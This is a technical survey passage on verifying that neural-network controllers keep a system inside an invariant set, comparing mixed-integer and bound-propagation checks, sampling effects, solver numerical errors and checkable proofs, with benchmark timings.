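An n-dimensional parallelotope has n pairs of parallel faces. To allow more, Harapanahalli and Coogan give each pair its own coordinate of y = Hx, where H has more rows than columns. The polytope then corresponds to the points in a higher-dimensional box that equal Hx for some state x.

For the position and velocity example, we can use the hexagon |x₁| ≤ 1, |x₂| ≤ 1, |x₁ + x₂| ≤ 1, with y₃ = x₁ + x₂ as the third coordinate. The third constraint removes the corner (1, 1), where the square failed the check. On the face x₁ = 1, the inequality x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 gives x₂ ≤ 0, so the position cannot increase.

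The extra coordinate also means that several formulas in y give the same x, and the velocity bound depends on which one is used. On the face y₃ = 1, the true velocity of y₃ is −2(x₁ + x₂) = −2. The standard pseudoinverse of H writes x₁ + x₂ as (y₁ + y₂ + 2y₃)/3. If y₁ and y₂ may take any value from −1 to 1, the upper bound on the velocity is 0. But y₁ + y₂ = 1 on this face, so neither can be negative, which improves the bound to −4/3. Writing x₁ + x₂ as y₃ gives exactly −2.

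Harapanahalli and Coogan use such relations to narrow the intervals on every face. More faces give more relations to choose from, and Gould, Harapanahalli and Coogan sample from these instead of using them all in *Automatic and Scalable Safety Verification using Interval Reachability with Subspace Sampling* (2025).

The method fixes the polytope and trains the controller to make the polytope invariant. The training objective penalizes every face where the velocity bound fails the sign condition or passes by less than a small margin. Gradient descent adjusts both the network's weights and the formula that recovers x from y. The program repeats the face check after each step and stops when every face passes, which certifies that the polytope is invariant under the finished controller.

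One test uses a segway with three state variables and up to 2% uncertainty in each of 11 physical parameters. The network has two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Compiling the program took 139 seconds and training took 11.4 seconds. FI-ODE, a method by Huang and colleagues that samples the boundary of a Lyapunov sublevel set, took 2,758 seconds, but its invariant set had about 100 times the volume. Harapanahalli and Coogan suspect this is because FI-ODE can shape its set during training, while their polytope is fixed.

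The other test is a platoon of vehicles, each with a position and a velocity. They share one network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons, and a disturbance changes each acceleration by up to 10%. Each vehicle adds three pairs of faces to the polytope.

| Vehicles | State variables | Faces | Compilation (seconds) | Training (seconds) | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 24 | 35.8 | 6.9 | 724 |
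| 10 | 20 | 60 | 64.4 | 57.7 | 725 |
| 16 | 32 | 96 | 128 | 170 | 807 |
| 22 | 44 | 132 | 264 | 408 | 890 |
| 28 | 56 | 168 | 478 | 1,040 | 1,267 |

With seven times as many state variables, a training step takes about 86 times as long. This is a large increase, but halving every side of a 56-dimensional box once would give about 7 × 10¹⁶ parts. The method avoids splitting the state space because training produces a controller that passes the check without it. The platoon's network was trained only to pass the check, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works when the controller must also perform a task. The times also don't show how often the check would certify an existing controller that wasn't trained to pass it.

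### Why neither certificate implies the other

The face check assumes the controller reacts continuously, but a digital controller holds each input until the next sample. In the example dx/dt = x + π(x), suppose the controller measures x = 1 and holds the input −2.2 for a time τ. The state then moves to 2.2 − 1.2e^τ. For τ = 1 this is −1.06, outside the interval, even though the continuous-time certificate is valid.

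The discrete-time certificate for the example loop doesn't help either. The map x⁺ = 2x + π(x) is the forward Euler approximation of this plant with step length 1, which assumes that the initial velocity stays constant over the step. It gives a next state of −0.2, with a margin of 0.8. The approximate model would keep the interval invariant for step lengths τ up to 1.67, but the real plant with a held input leaves the interval for τ above 0.98.

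Even without a held input, approximating the motion in discrete time can destroy invariance. *Invariance Preserving Discretization Methods of Dynamical Systems* (Horváth, Song and Terlaky, 2016) proves that for linear systems, a polyhedron that is invariant in continuous time stays invariant under forward Euler if the step is short enough. An ellipsoid may have no such step length. For example, if a trajectory circles along the boundary of a disc, every Euler step from the boundary follows the tangent and ends outside the disc. The usable step lengths can also form separate ranges, according to *Steplength Thresholds for Invariance Preserving of Discretization Methods of Dynamical Systems* (2014), so a set that is invariant at one step length may not be at a shorter one.

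A certificate for an exact sampled model doesn't cover the time between samples. Suppose the state turns by 90 degrees around the origin between samples while its distance from the origin shrinks steadily by 10%. For the square [−1, 1]², all four facet tests return 0.9, so the sampled model passes. But halfway to the next sample, the corner (1, 1) has moved to about (0, 1.34), outside the square.

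Schutz, Vallon and colleagues (2025), in *On Sampling Time and Invariance*, show a similar effect for a double integrator whose position, velocity and input must stay between −10 and 10. They compute the largest set in which some permitted input always keeps the next sample inside. The set for a sampling time of 1.5 contains states that the set for 0.5 excludes. For example, from position 9 and velocity 6, holding an input of −8 for 1.5 time units brings the position back to 9, but it reaches 11.25 in between. To prevent this, they also require the constraints to hold at intermediate samples and add a disturbance bound that covers modelling errors and the motion between those samples.

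Faster sampling reduces the error from holding the input but may not remove the violation. Bahati, Ong and Ames (2023), in *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, simulate a cruise controller that is safe in continuous time. When started on the boundary of the safe set, the sampled version leaves the set regardless of the sampling frequency. They prevent this by making the controller robust to the difference between the current state and the last measured one.

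The face check can also include this difference as a measurement error e, so that the controller receives x + e. Harapanahalli and colleagues describe how to widen the controller bounds for such errors. In the example, the speed is at most 1 + 2.2 = 3.2 inside the interval, so |e| ≤ 3.2τ. At x = 1 the velocity is −1.2 − 2.2e, which can't be positive if |e| ≤ 0.545. The check therefore certifies the sampled controller at all times, including between samples, for τ up to 0.17. The true limit is 0.98; the check gives a lower one because it combines the highest speed with the worst direction of the error throughout each interval.

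## Choosing between the two: running time and false failures

With a linear plant, a ReLU controller and unlimited time, both approaches give the right answer, as long as the relaxed check can split neurons. In practice, runs have a time limit. If the exact check times out on a forward-invariant set, that is also a false failure, so a slow exact check can reject as many forward-invariant sets as a loose bound does.

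### What drives the cost

The exact check solves one mixed-integer program for each facet of the set. Each program searches over the modes of the unstable neurons and, if the plant is piecewise affine, over its regions. *Robust stabilization of polytopic systems via fast and reliable neural network-based approximations* (2022), which compares networks with a stabilising baseline controller, reports that computation time is quite sensitive to the number of facets of the invariant set.

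The total number of neurons predicts solve time poorly. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), Tjeng and colleagues timed the exact encoding on image classifiers. Two of their networks had the same architecture, with 4,804 ReLUs. The one with about 121 unstable neurons took 3.5 seconds on average, and the one with about 546 took 136 seconds. Their slowest network had only 500 ReLUs, but about 298 were unstable, and it took 312 seconds.

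A much larger network, with 48,064 ReLUs of which about 312 were unstable, took only 46 seconds. This is probably because the method could rule out about seven of the nine wrong labels in advance for this network, but none for the slowest one. Similarly, each facet that passes the relaxed check saves work because it needs no mixed-integer program.

With a linear plant, the solver doesn't branch on the state variables because they are continuous. Schwan and colleagues point out that the complexity of their programs doesn't depend on the state dimension. A nonlinear plant weakens this advantage, because enclosing a term on a grid takes many more binary variables when the term depends on several state variables.

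The relaxed check takes one backward pass per facet and sub-box, plus the passes that compute pre-activation bounds, which all facets can share. For a box with 12 state variables, the first attempt takes 24 backward passes, one per facet. Halving each axis once creates 4,096 sub-boxes and raises the total to 98,304 passes, which a graphics processor that handles 50,000 at a time can run in two batches. Halving every axis again takes about 403 million passes, or about 8,000 batches.

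### How CLIPPER combines plant and controller

According to Akinwande and colleagues' paper on FaBRIC, propagation methods usually handle more state variables but lose precision, while mixed-integer methods keep more precision but need much more computation. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett try to avoid this trade-off with CLIPPER, a verifier that uses polyhedral enclosures of the plant in bound propagation.

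Where earlier tools encoded such an enclosure with binary variables, CLIPPER replaces it with one affine lower bound and one affine upper bound over a whole box. For the upper bound, it takes any slope a and sets the constant to

b = max (U(p) − a·p) over all grid points p,

where U(p) is the enclosure's upper value at p. The bound a·x + b is then at least U at every grid point. Since the upper surface is flat between neighbouring grid points, the bound also holds everywhere else in the box. Every slope is valid, so CLIPPER can optimise the slopes by gradient descent, as α-CROWN does for neurons.

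Take the cubic loop x⁺ = 2x + x³ + π(x) on [−1, 1], with the exact control −2.2x so that only the plant needs bounding. The upper values 0, 0 and 1 at the grid points −1, 0 and 1 enclose x³ from above. For slopes between 0 and 0.5 the constant is 1 − a, and the bound on the successor is

(a − 0.2)x + 1 − a.

With a = 0, its maximum is 1.2, which gives the same false failure as when x³ was treated as a disturbance. Any slope from 0.2 to 0.5 gives the true maximum, 0.8.

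If the bounds are still too loose, CLIPPER can split a neuron, or split a state variable along a grid line and recompute the constants on each side. It estimates the benefit of each split from the gradient of the final bound and makes the one with the largest estimate. Backward substitution runs through the plant and the controller together.

For longer runs, CLIPPER normally encloses the states in a box after every step. If the boxes are too imprecise, it can carry linear bounds back through several steps at once, which preserves the relationship between early and late states. A one-step check doesn't need this.

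### Running times on the 2025 benchmarks

The three authors tested CLIPPER on 12 problems from the 2025 edition of ARCH-COMP, a competition for tools that verify control systems. Each problem asks whether a loop reaches a goal, avoids unsafe states, or both, within a fixed number of steps. They compared it with five other tools:

- OVERTVerify, from Sidrane and colleagues, and OvertPoly encode the ReLUs exactly and enclose the plant, using mixed-integer programs for both.
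- CROWN-Reach bounds the controller linearly and describes the plant with Taylor models, which are polynomials with an error term.
- immrax combines interval methods for the plant with CROWN bounds on the controller.
- CORA represents both with generalised zonotopes.

The two mixed-integer tools support only four of the 12 problems. The specification holds in three of them: a cruise controller that must keep its distance from the car ahead, a cart with a rotating actuator (TORA 1), and the unicycle model of a car. Times are in seconds.

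| | Cruise control | TORA 1 | Unicycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Steps | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| Hidden neurons | 100 | 300 | 500 |
| CLIPPER | 0.5 | 0.7 | 79.1 |
| OvertPoly | 12 | 562 | 3,941 |
| OVERTVerify | 111 | 984 | 16,348 |
| CROWN-Reach | inconclusive | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| immrax | 10 | 6.1 | inconclusive |
| CORA | 60.4 | 2.0 | 13.3 |

CLIPPER was 24 to 800 times as fast as OvertPoly on these problems, and about 200 to 1,400 times as fast as OVERTVerify. The gap was much smaller on the fourth problem, a pendulum with two state variables, where CLIPPER computed the reachable states in 0.2 seconds, OvertPoly in 1.1 seconds and OVERTVerify in 0.7 seconds.

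Part of the difference comes from hardware. CLIPPER used a consumer graphics card, while the mixed-integer tools used Gurobi, a commercial solver, with default settings and no time limit. But being able to run on such a card is also one of the main practical advantages of bound propagation.

CLIPPER wasn't always the fastest. CORA took a sixth of the time on the unicycle and was faster on two robot navigation problems. The paper suggests this is because CLIPPER encloses the states in boxes, which fit poorly when the reachable set rotates. The poor fit matters less when checking invariance, because a facet test needs to bound only how far the successor states extend in one direction.

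### False failures on the same benchmarks

According to *Closing the Loop*, the specification holds in eight of the 12 problems. On these eight, every inconclusive result is a false failure.

| Tool | Certified | Inconclusive | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPPER | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| CORA | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| immrax | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| OvertPoly | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| OVERTVerify | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| CROWN-Reach | 1 | 7 | 0 |

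The mixed-integer tools had no false failures on the problems they support. The controllers in the other five problems use sigmoid or tanh functions, which are curved, so the ReLU encoding doesn't apply.

CROWN-Reach was inconclusive on cruise control, TORA 1 and the unicycle, while both mixed-integer tools certified the loop in all three. Linear bounds on the controller can't fully explain these false failures, because CLIPPER also uses linear bounds and certified all three problems faster than the mixed-integer tools. CROWN-Reach analyses the network and the plant with different kinds of approximation, whereas CLIPPER bounds them together and splits where the bounds are loose.

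The seven inconclusive results also overstate how often CROWN-Reach would fail in normal use. CROWN-Reach has no discrete-time mode, so the comparison had to use a modified version of its source code. The comparison also counts errors as inconclusive, so some of the seven may not be due to loose bounds.

The results call for some caution because the authors built the tool that did best. To reduce the risk of an unfair comparison, they checked the settings of CORA, immrax and CROWN-Reach against those used in the competition. They reran CORA after finding that it had been using one general setting, and they gave immrax the same split of the unicycle's heading as CLIPPER. One difference remains on cruise control, where CORA crashed with its competition setting.

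No tool certified the remaining two problems, a quadrotor and a docking spacecraft. Those results are false failures only if the authors are right that both specifications hold.

*Closing the Loop* also includes a harder test, an emergency braking system whose controller processes images. Cai, Fan and Bak had divided its state space of distance and speed into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 undecided, with neither a proof of safety nor a simulated crash. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of these, leaving 2,752 undecided.

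Nearly all of that progress seems to come from a simple argument that ignores the network. The controller's output can't be negative, so the worst it can do is not brake at all. A cell is safe if drag alone would stop the car in time, and this appears to settle 1,105 cells. According to the paper, the remaining cells will probably need neuron splits, which CLIPPER supports but didn't select in any of the experiments.

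### What carries over to a one-step check

These results come from runs of many steps, so they don't directly measure how the two approaches compare on invariance. The eight problems whose specifications hold run for 20 to 50 steps, and OvertPoly encodes all the steps in a single program, with new binary variables for each one. An invariance check needs only one step, so the gap in running time between the exact approach and linear bounds could be much smaller. Linear bounds should also do better, because their errors can't accumulate over many steps.

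However, a candidate set is usually much larger than the starting sets in these benchmarks. On the unicycle, CLIPPER's first pass found only 7 unstable neurons out of 500. A set that covers a wide range of positions and headings would probably have many more, which would slow the exact check and loosen the linear bounds.

CLIPPER split no neurons on the 12 problems because most of the error came from the plant. The benchmarks therefore mainly compare ways of handling a nonlinear plant. The mixed-integer tools relax the plant too, so their results can't show how a fully exact check would perform. The benchmarks also provide little evidence about linear plants with large controllers, where all the error comes from the neurons.

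Two further experiments concerned CLIPPER's design. The first compared ways of bounding the unicycle's nonlinear terms, such as x₄ cos x₃. CLIPPER normally bounds each term as one function of two variables. The alternatives bound the cosine and the product separately, using either OVERT's bounds or the usual CROWN rules. All three versions optimised their slopes for 50 gradient steps, without splitting.

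| Method | Volume after 15 steps | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Each term as a whole | 4.07 × 10⁻⁶ | 12.4 |
| Separate parts, OVERT bounds | 1.23 × 10⁻⁶ | 88.3 |
| Separate parts, CROWN bounds | 1.21 × 10⁻⁶ | 88.0 |

The alternatives took seven times as long as CLIPPER, but their boxes had less than a third of the volume. In four dimensions, that makes the sides of CLIPPER's box about 35% longer on average. This difference could make an invariance check with a small margin fail, so it may be worth trying the slower bounds before splitting.

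The second experiment compared splitting only the initial states with also splitting the states at later steps. Both versions stopped at 96 parts. Splitting later states made the final set 1.4 times smaller on the unicycle but took 25% longer. On a rigid-body attitude control problem, it made the set 1.7 times smaller and took 15% longer. This advantage doesn't carry over to checking invariance, because a one-step check has no intermediate states to split.

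### Evidence from other work

No published comparison appears to time the exact and relaxed checks on the same one-step invariance problems. The closest is a test by Yang and colleagues on Lyapunov conditions, where mixed-integer programming was slightly faster on a pendulum and about nine times slower on a six-variable aircraft.

Two recent papers check invariance, but neither compares mixed-integer encodings with linear bound propagation. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) uses α,β-CROWN to verify robust forward invariance. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) does give times for checking positive invariance, but it uses a third method, which lists all the linear regions of a ReLU network that defines the set and then checks the condition on each one. Listing the regions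 takes far longer than checking them.

*Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (Liao, Genest and colleagues, 2025) compares the solvers more directly, running α,β-CROWN and a full mixed-integer encoding on an image classifier with five layers of 100 neurons. Attacks showed that at most 90% of the images could be robust. With a limit of 2,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN verified 40% and took 1,026 seconds on average. The full encoding also verified 40%, but with a limit of 10,000 seconds and an average of 6,100. Although the full encoding is exact, it left as many images undecided as the relaxed method because it ran out of time.

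Liao and colleagues get better results by combining the two methods. They first run α,β-CROWN for a short time. For the images this leaves undecided, they bound one neuron after another with small mixed-integer programs. Each program uses binary variables only for the few ReLUs that matter most for that bound, and triangle relaxations for the rest. They choose these ReLUs by solving one linear program and checking whether each neuron is on or off in the solution. This selection rule reaches the same accuracy as an earlier one with about a sixth as many binary variables.

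On the six hard networks, the combination reduced the share of undecided images from 20–58% to 8–15%, and average times ranged from 46 to 420 seconds. These networks are classifiers with too many inputs for input splitting to be practical in most cases, so the gain may be smaller for a plant with few state variables.

*FocusBranch* (2026), which verifies that changing a few pixels can't change a classification, also uses mixed-integer programming only as a last resort. Of the 2,799 cases it verified, it called the solver in only 206 (7.4%). This figure leaves out the cases it couldn't verify, which may have needed the solver more often.

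Researchers who use mixed-integer methods also see running time as the methods' main weakness. In the TU Dortmund doctoral thesis *Neural Networks for Control*, Teichrib (2026) writes that these methods must become more efficient before they can be widely used, and warns that programs comparing a network with an MPC controller may scale badly with the size of both. Teichrib and Schulze Darup had already suggested a faster replacement, and the thesis names semidefinite programming as one option. Li and colleagues, who developed α,β-CROWN, also write that mixed-integer methods typically scale poorly, because they make little use of graphics processors.

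Teichrib also shows how much removing binary variables can help when computing how quickly an MPC controller's output can change with the state. Solving small preliminary programs identified constraints that are never active, or are active only where the output is constant, so the main program could omit them. Symmetry reduced the region to search. Together with a more compact formulation, these steps made the calculation 58 times faster on average and 598 times faster in the best case.

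Symmetry can also halve the number of facet tests. In the example loop, f(−x) = −f(x), so the test of the right-hand facet also covers the left-hand one. But a trained network usually has such a symmetry only approximately, unless its designer built it in.

### An order for the checks

The evidence favours starting with the fastest method and passing on only what it can't settle:

1. *Search for a violating state.* This takes only simulations and gradients, and a single violation settles the question.
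2. *Run the relaxed check on the whole set.* Include the plant in the backward substitution and optimise the slopes. Facets that pass need no further work.
3. *Split for a short time.* Continue only with the undecided facets and parts.
4. *Use the exact check on the rest.* Reuse the pre-activation bounds from the earlier steps, since tight bounds let the solver discard more cases, as *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* notes.

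In the example loop, the first two steps are inconclusive. Splitting the interval at 0 then takes only four more backward passes, one for each facet on each half, whereas going straight to the exact check would require solving six linear programs.

If the plant is linear or piecewise affine and the bounds leave few unstable neurons, the exact check can directly follow the search. Twenty unstable neurons, for example, allow only about a million on-off patterns. The exact check also returns the true margin, which helps determine how large a disturbance the loop can tolerate.

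The third step needs a strict time limit. When Liao and colleagues raised the limit for α,β-CROWN from 30 to 2,000 seconds, the share of verified images rose by at most five percentage points on any of their seven networks. If the undecided part of the candidate set has stopped shrinking, it is better to move on. With many state variables and few unstable neurons, it makes sense to split neurons instead of the set, or to go straight to the exact check.

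If the margin is zero, splitting the set may never finish, which is another reason to skip it. With a linear plant, the exact check can still find the maximum, up to the solver's precision.

The fourth step helps little if most of the error comes from the plant. In that case, a finer enclosure or more splitting of the state works better. For controllers with sigmoid or tanh functions, splitting is the only option.

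If the exact check is also too slow, the partial encoding of Liao and colleagues is a compromise. It remains sound, and one can add binary variables until the facet passes or time runs out.

The last resort is to retrain the controller so that it is easier to verify. Liao and colleagues tested a network with 107,496 ReLUs whose training had made it easy to verify. α,β-CROWN decided every image, taking two seconds on average, but the network classified only 29% of them correctly. Retraining a controller this way could worsen its control performance, so the retrained controller needs testing on its task as well as a new invariance check.

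## How far a pass can be trusted

A check covers only the states and behaviours that its program contains. If the program leaves out a state whose successor lies outside the candidate set, the check can pass when it should fail. A wrong constant or rounding in the solver can remove such a state. The controller on the device may also differ from the one in the program.

### A big-M constant that is too small

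In the example loop with gain 3.2, x⁺ = −1.2x, so every state with magnitude above 1/1.2 ≈ 0.833 leaves [−1, 1] in one step. An engineer encodes the controller with both big-M constants set to 0.5 (l = −0.5 and u = 0.5), but the true pre-activations range from −1 to 1.

At x = 0.8, the encoding requires y₁ ≥ 0.8 and y₁ ≤ 0.5t, which is impossible for either value of t. At x = −0.8, it requires y₁ ≥ 0 and y₁ ≤ −0.8 + 0.5(1 − t), which is also impossible. The constraints exclude every state outside [−0.5, 0.5], so the solver searches only that interval. It reports a maximum of 0.6 for each facet, and the set passes with an apparent margin of 0.4.

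Simulating the solver's worst state doesn't reveal the mistake. For the right-hand facet, that state is x = −0.5, and its real successor is 0.6, which matches the solver's value. An engineer can easily make this mistake by computing valid bounds for a small set and then enlarging the set without updating them, or by using the largest pre-activation seen in simulations as a bound.

The main safeguard is to prove each layer's bounds from the candidate set and the earlier layers, without using the big-M constraints of the neuron being bounded. In the faulty program, the first pre-activation can't exceed 0.5, so maximising it there would seem to confirm the wrong constant.

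Another useful test is to check that known states are feasible by fixing x at a simulated state, solving the program, and comparing its x⁺ with the output of the real code. At x = 1, the faulty program has no solution, which exposes the error. A random state from [−1, 1] would miss it half the time, so the test should include corners and states with extreme pre-activations. The same comparison can catch swapped bounds or a forgotten rescaling of the network's inputs.

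These tests matter most when the program searches directly for a violating state. An "infeasible" result then certifies the set, but a program with too many constraints can return the same result even when a violating state exists.

### Which numerical errors are dangerous

Solvers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds results, and they accept small violations of the constraints. An error that removes behaviours from the program or lowers a bound can cause a false pass, but one that only adds behaviours can cause only false failures, because it can't lower the maximum.

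The solver's tolerance on binary variables allows behaviours that the real controller does not have. Gurobi's *IntFeasTol* page gives a default of 10⁻⁵, so a variable within 10⁻⁵ of a whole number counts as whole. With a big-M constant u of 10,000, a neuron with t = 10⁻⁵ counts as off, but the constraint y ≤ ut still allows it an output of 0.1. A neuron that counts as on can exceed its true output by the same amount. In the example loop with its original gain of 2.2, this slack could raise the right-hand maximum from 0.2 to 0.42. With a constant of 1,000,000, the slack would be 10, and the set could fail the check. With the proven bounds of −1 and 1, the slack is only 10⁻⁵.

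Gurobi warns that lowering the tolerance often makes solving take much longer and has limited success, and recommends a setting called IntegralityFocus instead. If the tolerance is too low, the solver may also falsely conclude that a problem is infeasible, according to *GUROBI MIP Integrality*, a page from AIMMS, which makes a modelling program that works with Gurobi. This error could cause an invariance check to pass falsely.

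A separate tolerance, 10⁻⁶ by default, applies to the variables' bounds and the other constraints. AIMMS's *GUROBI General Feasibility* gives the same warning about setting it too low. By itself, this tolerance also adds behaviours, since it lets the state lie slightly outside the candidate set.

Rounding errors can go either way, so they can cause a false pass. If a computed pre-activation bound is slightly too tight, it cuts off real states. If a subproblem has a true maximum of 1.000000001 but the solver computes 0.999999999, the solver may discard a violation of the limit 1. A script can also cause a false pass by reading the incumbent instead of the upper bound. Solvers usually stop when the two are close but not equal, and only the upper bound can certify a facet.

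### Attacks on complete verifiers

Researchers have shown that such errors can defeat verifiers that are complete in theory. Two attacks targeted MIPVerify, a mixed-integer verifier by Tjeng and colleagues.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, darkened each of 64 images until MIPVerify could only just prove that small changes wouldn't alter its classification. They then took the most vulnerable image within the permitted changes and added random perturbations of around 10⁻⁷, hoping that rounding in the real network would change the classification. Across five implementations of the same type of network, they contradicted the verifier in 82 of 320 cases.

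CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original images from one of the two datasets, but none of the darkened ones. Its looser bounds happened to leave a safety margin. But Jia and Rinard also fooled CROWN with a network designed for the purpose. CROWN merges neurons that are always on into the next layer, which changes how the calculation rounds.

The attack on MIPVerify works only when the verified property barely holds, so a facet with a margin of 0.8 would not be vulnerable to it. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack without this restriction. In double precision, 2⁵⁴ + 1 − 2⁵⁴ gives 0 when calculated from left to right, because the 1 is lost in rounding. Adding the 1 last gives the correct answer, 1. The attack uses a neuron whose output depends on this order. The running network adds the 1 last, while the solver may add the terms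 in another order and treat the neuron as always off.

Three solvers, Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK, gave the wrong answer in every run across 8,500 parameter settings. A weight of 2⁵⁴ is easy to spot, but spreading it over 20 layers reduces the typical weight to about 6.5. All three solvers still gave wrong answers on at least 92% of the networks disguised this way.

This is a serious problem for an authority judging a vendor's finished controller, because the vendor could hide a switch that the verifier misses. No margin would help, since the real control could differ from the verified one by any amount. Zombori and colleagues propose adding a very small perturbation to the weights, which stops this attack, but they expect that other attacks exist.

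### How often current verifiers are wrong

The annual verification competition gives some idea of how often errors occur without an attacker. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the following results for four of the 13 tools:

| Tool | Instances verified | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |
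| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |

The last column also includes missing counterexamples, so not all of these errors are false passes. But some false passes may have gone unnoticed, because nobody knows the right answer to most of the problems, and a false pass is usually discovered only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the constraints, so one tool could prove a property and another refute it, and both could be right under the scoring rules. In 2026, the input had to satisfy its constraints exactly. If the output missed its constraints by at most 10⁻⁴, the counterexample still earned points but couldn't discredit another tool's proof.

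*SoundnessBench* tests for false passes. *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (2024), which introduced it, notes that most benchmarks lack known answers. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every problem in its version of the benchmark has a counterexample, and some are designed to be hard to find by gradient search. Any claimed proof therefore probably indicates a bug. Engineers can test their own software in the same way, for example on the loop with gain 3.2.

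### Exact arithmetic

A solver can avoid rounding errors by calculating with fractions. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) describes an exact mode that solves mixed-integer linear programs with rational data without numerical tolerances. A facet test with a linear plant is such a program, since every floating-point weight is a rational number.

Jia and Rinard named three obstacles to solving the mixed-integer program in exact arithmetic. They doubted that exact solvers would be fast enough for neural networks, though their image classifiers were much larger than many controllers. The calculations that produce the program, including the pre-activation bounds, would also have to be exact. Finally, the result would hold only for a network that runs in exact arithmetic, which no deep learning library they knew of offered.

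*Directed rounding* has been considered more practical. The program rounds every upper bound up and every lower bound down, so rounding can only make the bounds looser. Any nonnegative multipliers give a valid upper bound, so one can take approximate multipliers from an ordinary solver and recompute only the final bound with directed rounding.

### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also output a proof that a much simpler program, a *proof checker*, can confirm. In the original example loop, a proof for the right-hand facet has two cases. If the second neuron is on, the objective is −0.2x − 2.2y₁. Adding 0.2(x + 1) and 2.2y₁, which are both nonnegative, gives 0.2, so the objective is at most 0.2. If the second neuron is off, the objective is 2x − 2.2y₁. Adding 2.2(y₁ − x) and 0.2x, which are both nonnegative in this case, gives 0, so the objective is at most 0. The checker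 only has to add up these terms and confirm that the cases cover everything, without repeating the search.

SCIP's exact mode writes such a certificate. Among network verifiers, Marabou also produces proofs, but *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that the proof checker is part of Marabou itself. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) points out that this checker, written in C++, raised doubts about whether it could be trusted, for example because of the precision of its floating-point calculations. Researchers then developed a checker that was formally proved correct.

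*PICID* (2025) identifies only one formally verified proof checker for neural network verification, which, according to the paper, can handle only small networks because it doesn't support basic optimisations. PICID instead produces proofs in Alethe, a standard format with an existing checker. Proofs can also become very long because verifiers record many unnecessary intermediate results. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes how to remove them. Checkable proofs are still not routine, and Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them in the neural network verification competition as a longer-term goal.

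A proof covers only the program that the solver received. With gain 3.2 and a big-M constant of 0.5, an exact solver would also report 0.6, and a checker would accept the proof. To prevent this, the checker also needs a definition of the network that the program is supposed to represent. *TorchLean* (2026) provides this in the proof assistant Lean, using one definition of the network both to run it and to verify it. It checks certificates from outside tools against this definition and can model finite precision explicitly.

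### The controller that actually runs

Even a correct proof about real numbers doesn't cover rounding in the controller's code. Software verifiers can analyse that code, but they often give no answer or a wrong one. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) compares eight of them on 912 tasks. Without added models of library functions, ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones, but ran out of time or memory on the other 750. CBMC gave 371 correct answers and 121 false alarms. PeSCo wrongly certified ten programs.

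A more practical approach is to prove that the loop tolerates errors up to a certain size, then make sure the code's errors stay within that limit. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) does this for safety over unlimited time. It first shows why some designs tolerate no error. If a robot can only move towards a wall, its only safe velocity when it touches the wall is exactly zero, and any positive error causes a collision. Allowing the robot to reverse solves the problem.

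For a simple robot controller, errors of up to 0.25 in both the measured distance and the chosen velocity have been proved safe. A 32-bit version has a rounding error of about 0.000005, far below that tolerance. Using the full tolerance can reduce the numbers to at most 17 bits and the running time from 68 to 30 machine cycles.

They also verify a cruise controller with 256 ReLUs. They had to revise the original safety argument because it assumed that the car could always brake at exactly its maximum rate. Proving that the network tolerates output errors of up to 1.0 took 9.3 minutes, compared with 2 minutes when no output errors were allowed for. The proof relies partly on nnenum, whose results in the competition are a reason for some caution.

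### Turning the margin into a tolerated error

For a polytope and a linear plant, the margins from the facet tests show how much error the loop can tolerate. Let m_i be the proven margin of row i, meaning h_i minus the upper bound on that facet's maximum. Suppose the real loop is

x⁺ = Ax + B(π(x + e) + r) + d,

where e is the error in the estimated state, r is the error in the control and d covers modelling errors and disturbances. Let ε_e, ε_r and ε_d be the largest magnitudes that any entry of these vectors can have. Let L be a constant such that an estimation error of size ε_e changes each control input by at most Lε_e. The set stays forward-invariant if every row satisfies

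‖H_i‖₁ε_d + ‖H_iB‖₁(ε_r + Lε_e) ≤ m_i,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a row's entries. The left side is an upper limit on how far all the errors together can push the successor towards facet i. The constant L must also hold slightly outside the candidate set, because x + e may lie there.

If d is the only error, the loop tolerates any ε_d up to the smallest value of m_i/‖H_i‖₁. For the diamond |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 1 with f(x) = 0.6x, each margin is 0.4 and each row of H has two entries of magnitude 1, so each coordinate can be off by up to 0.2.

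In the original example loop, the condition is

ε_d + ε_r + 2.2ε_e ≤ 0.8.

A sensor error of 0.1 uses up 0.22 of the margin. If rounding changes the control by at most 0.01, the loop can still tolerate a modelling error of 0.57.

The value L = 2.2 is the controller's true slope. For a larger network, multiplying together each layer's largest row sum of absolute weights quickly gives a valid L, but this L can be too pessimistic. In the example it is 4.4, which halves the tolerated sensor error from about 0.36 to 0.18. Including e as a variable in the facet test avoids the need for L.

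ε_r can include the error from quantised weights, which the device stores with fewer digits. If the device rounds the gain of 2.2 to 2.25, the control changes by at most 0.05 on [−1, 1]. The rounded weights define another ReLU network, so it is usually better to repeat the check on that network and use ε_r only for rounding during the calculation.

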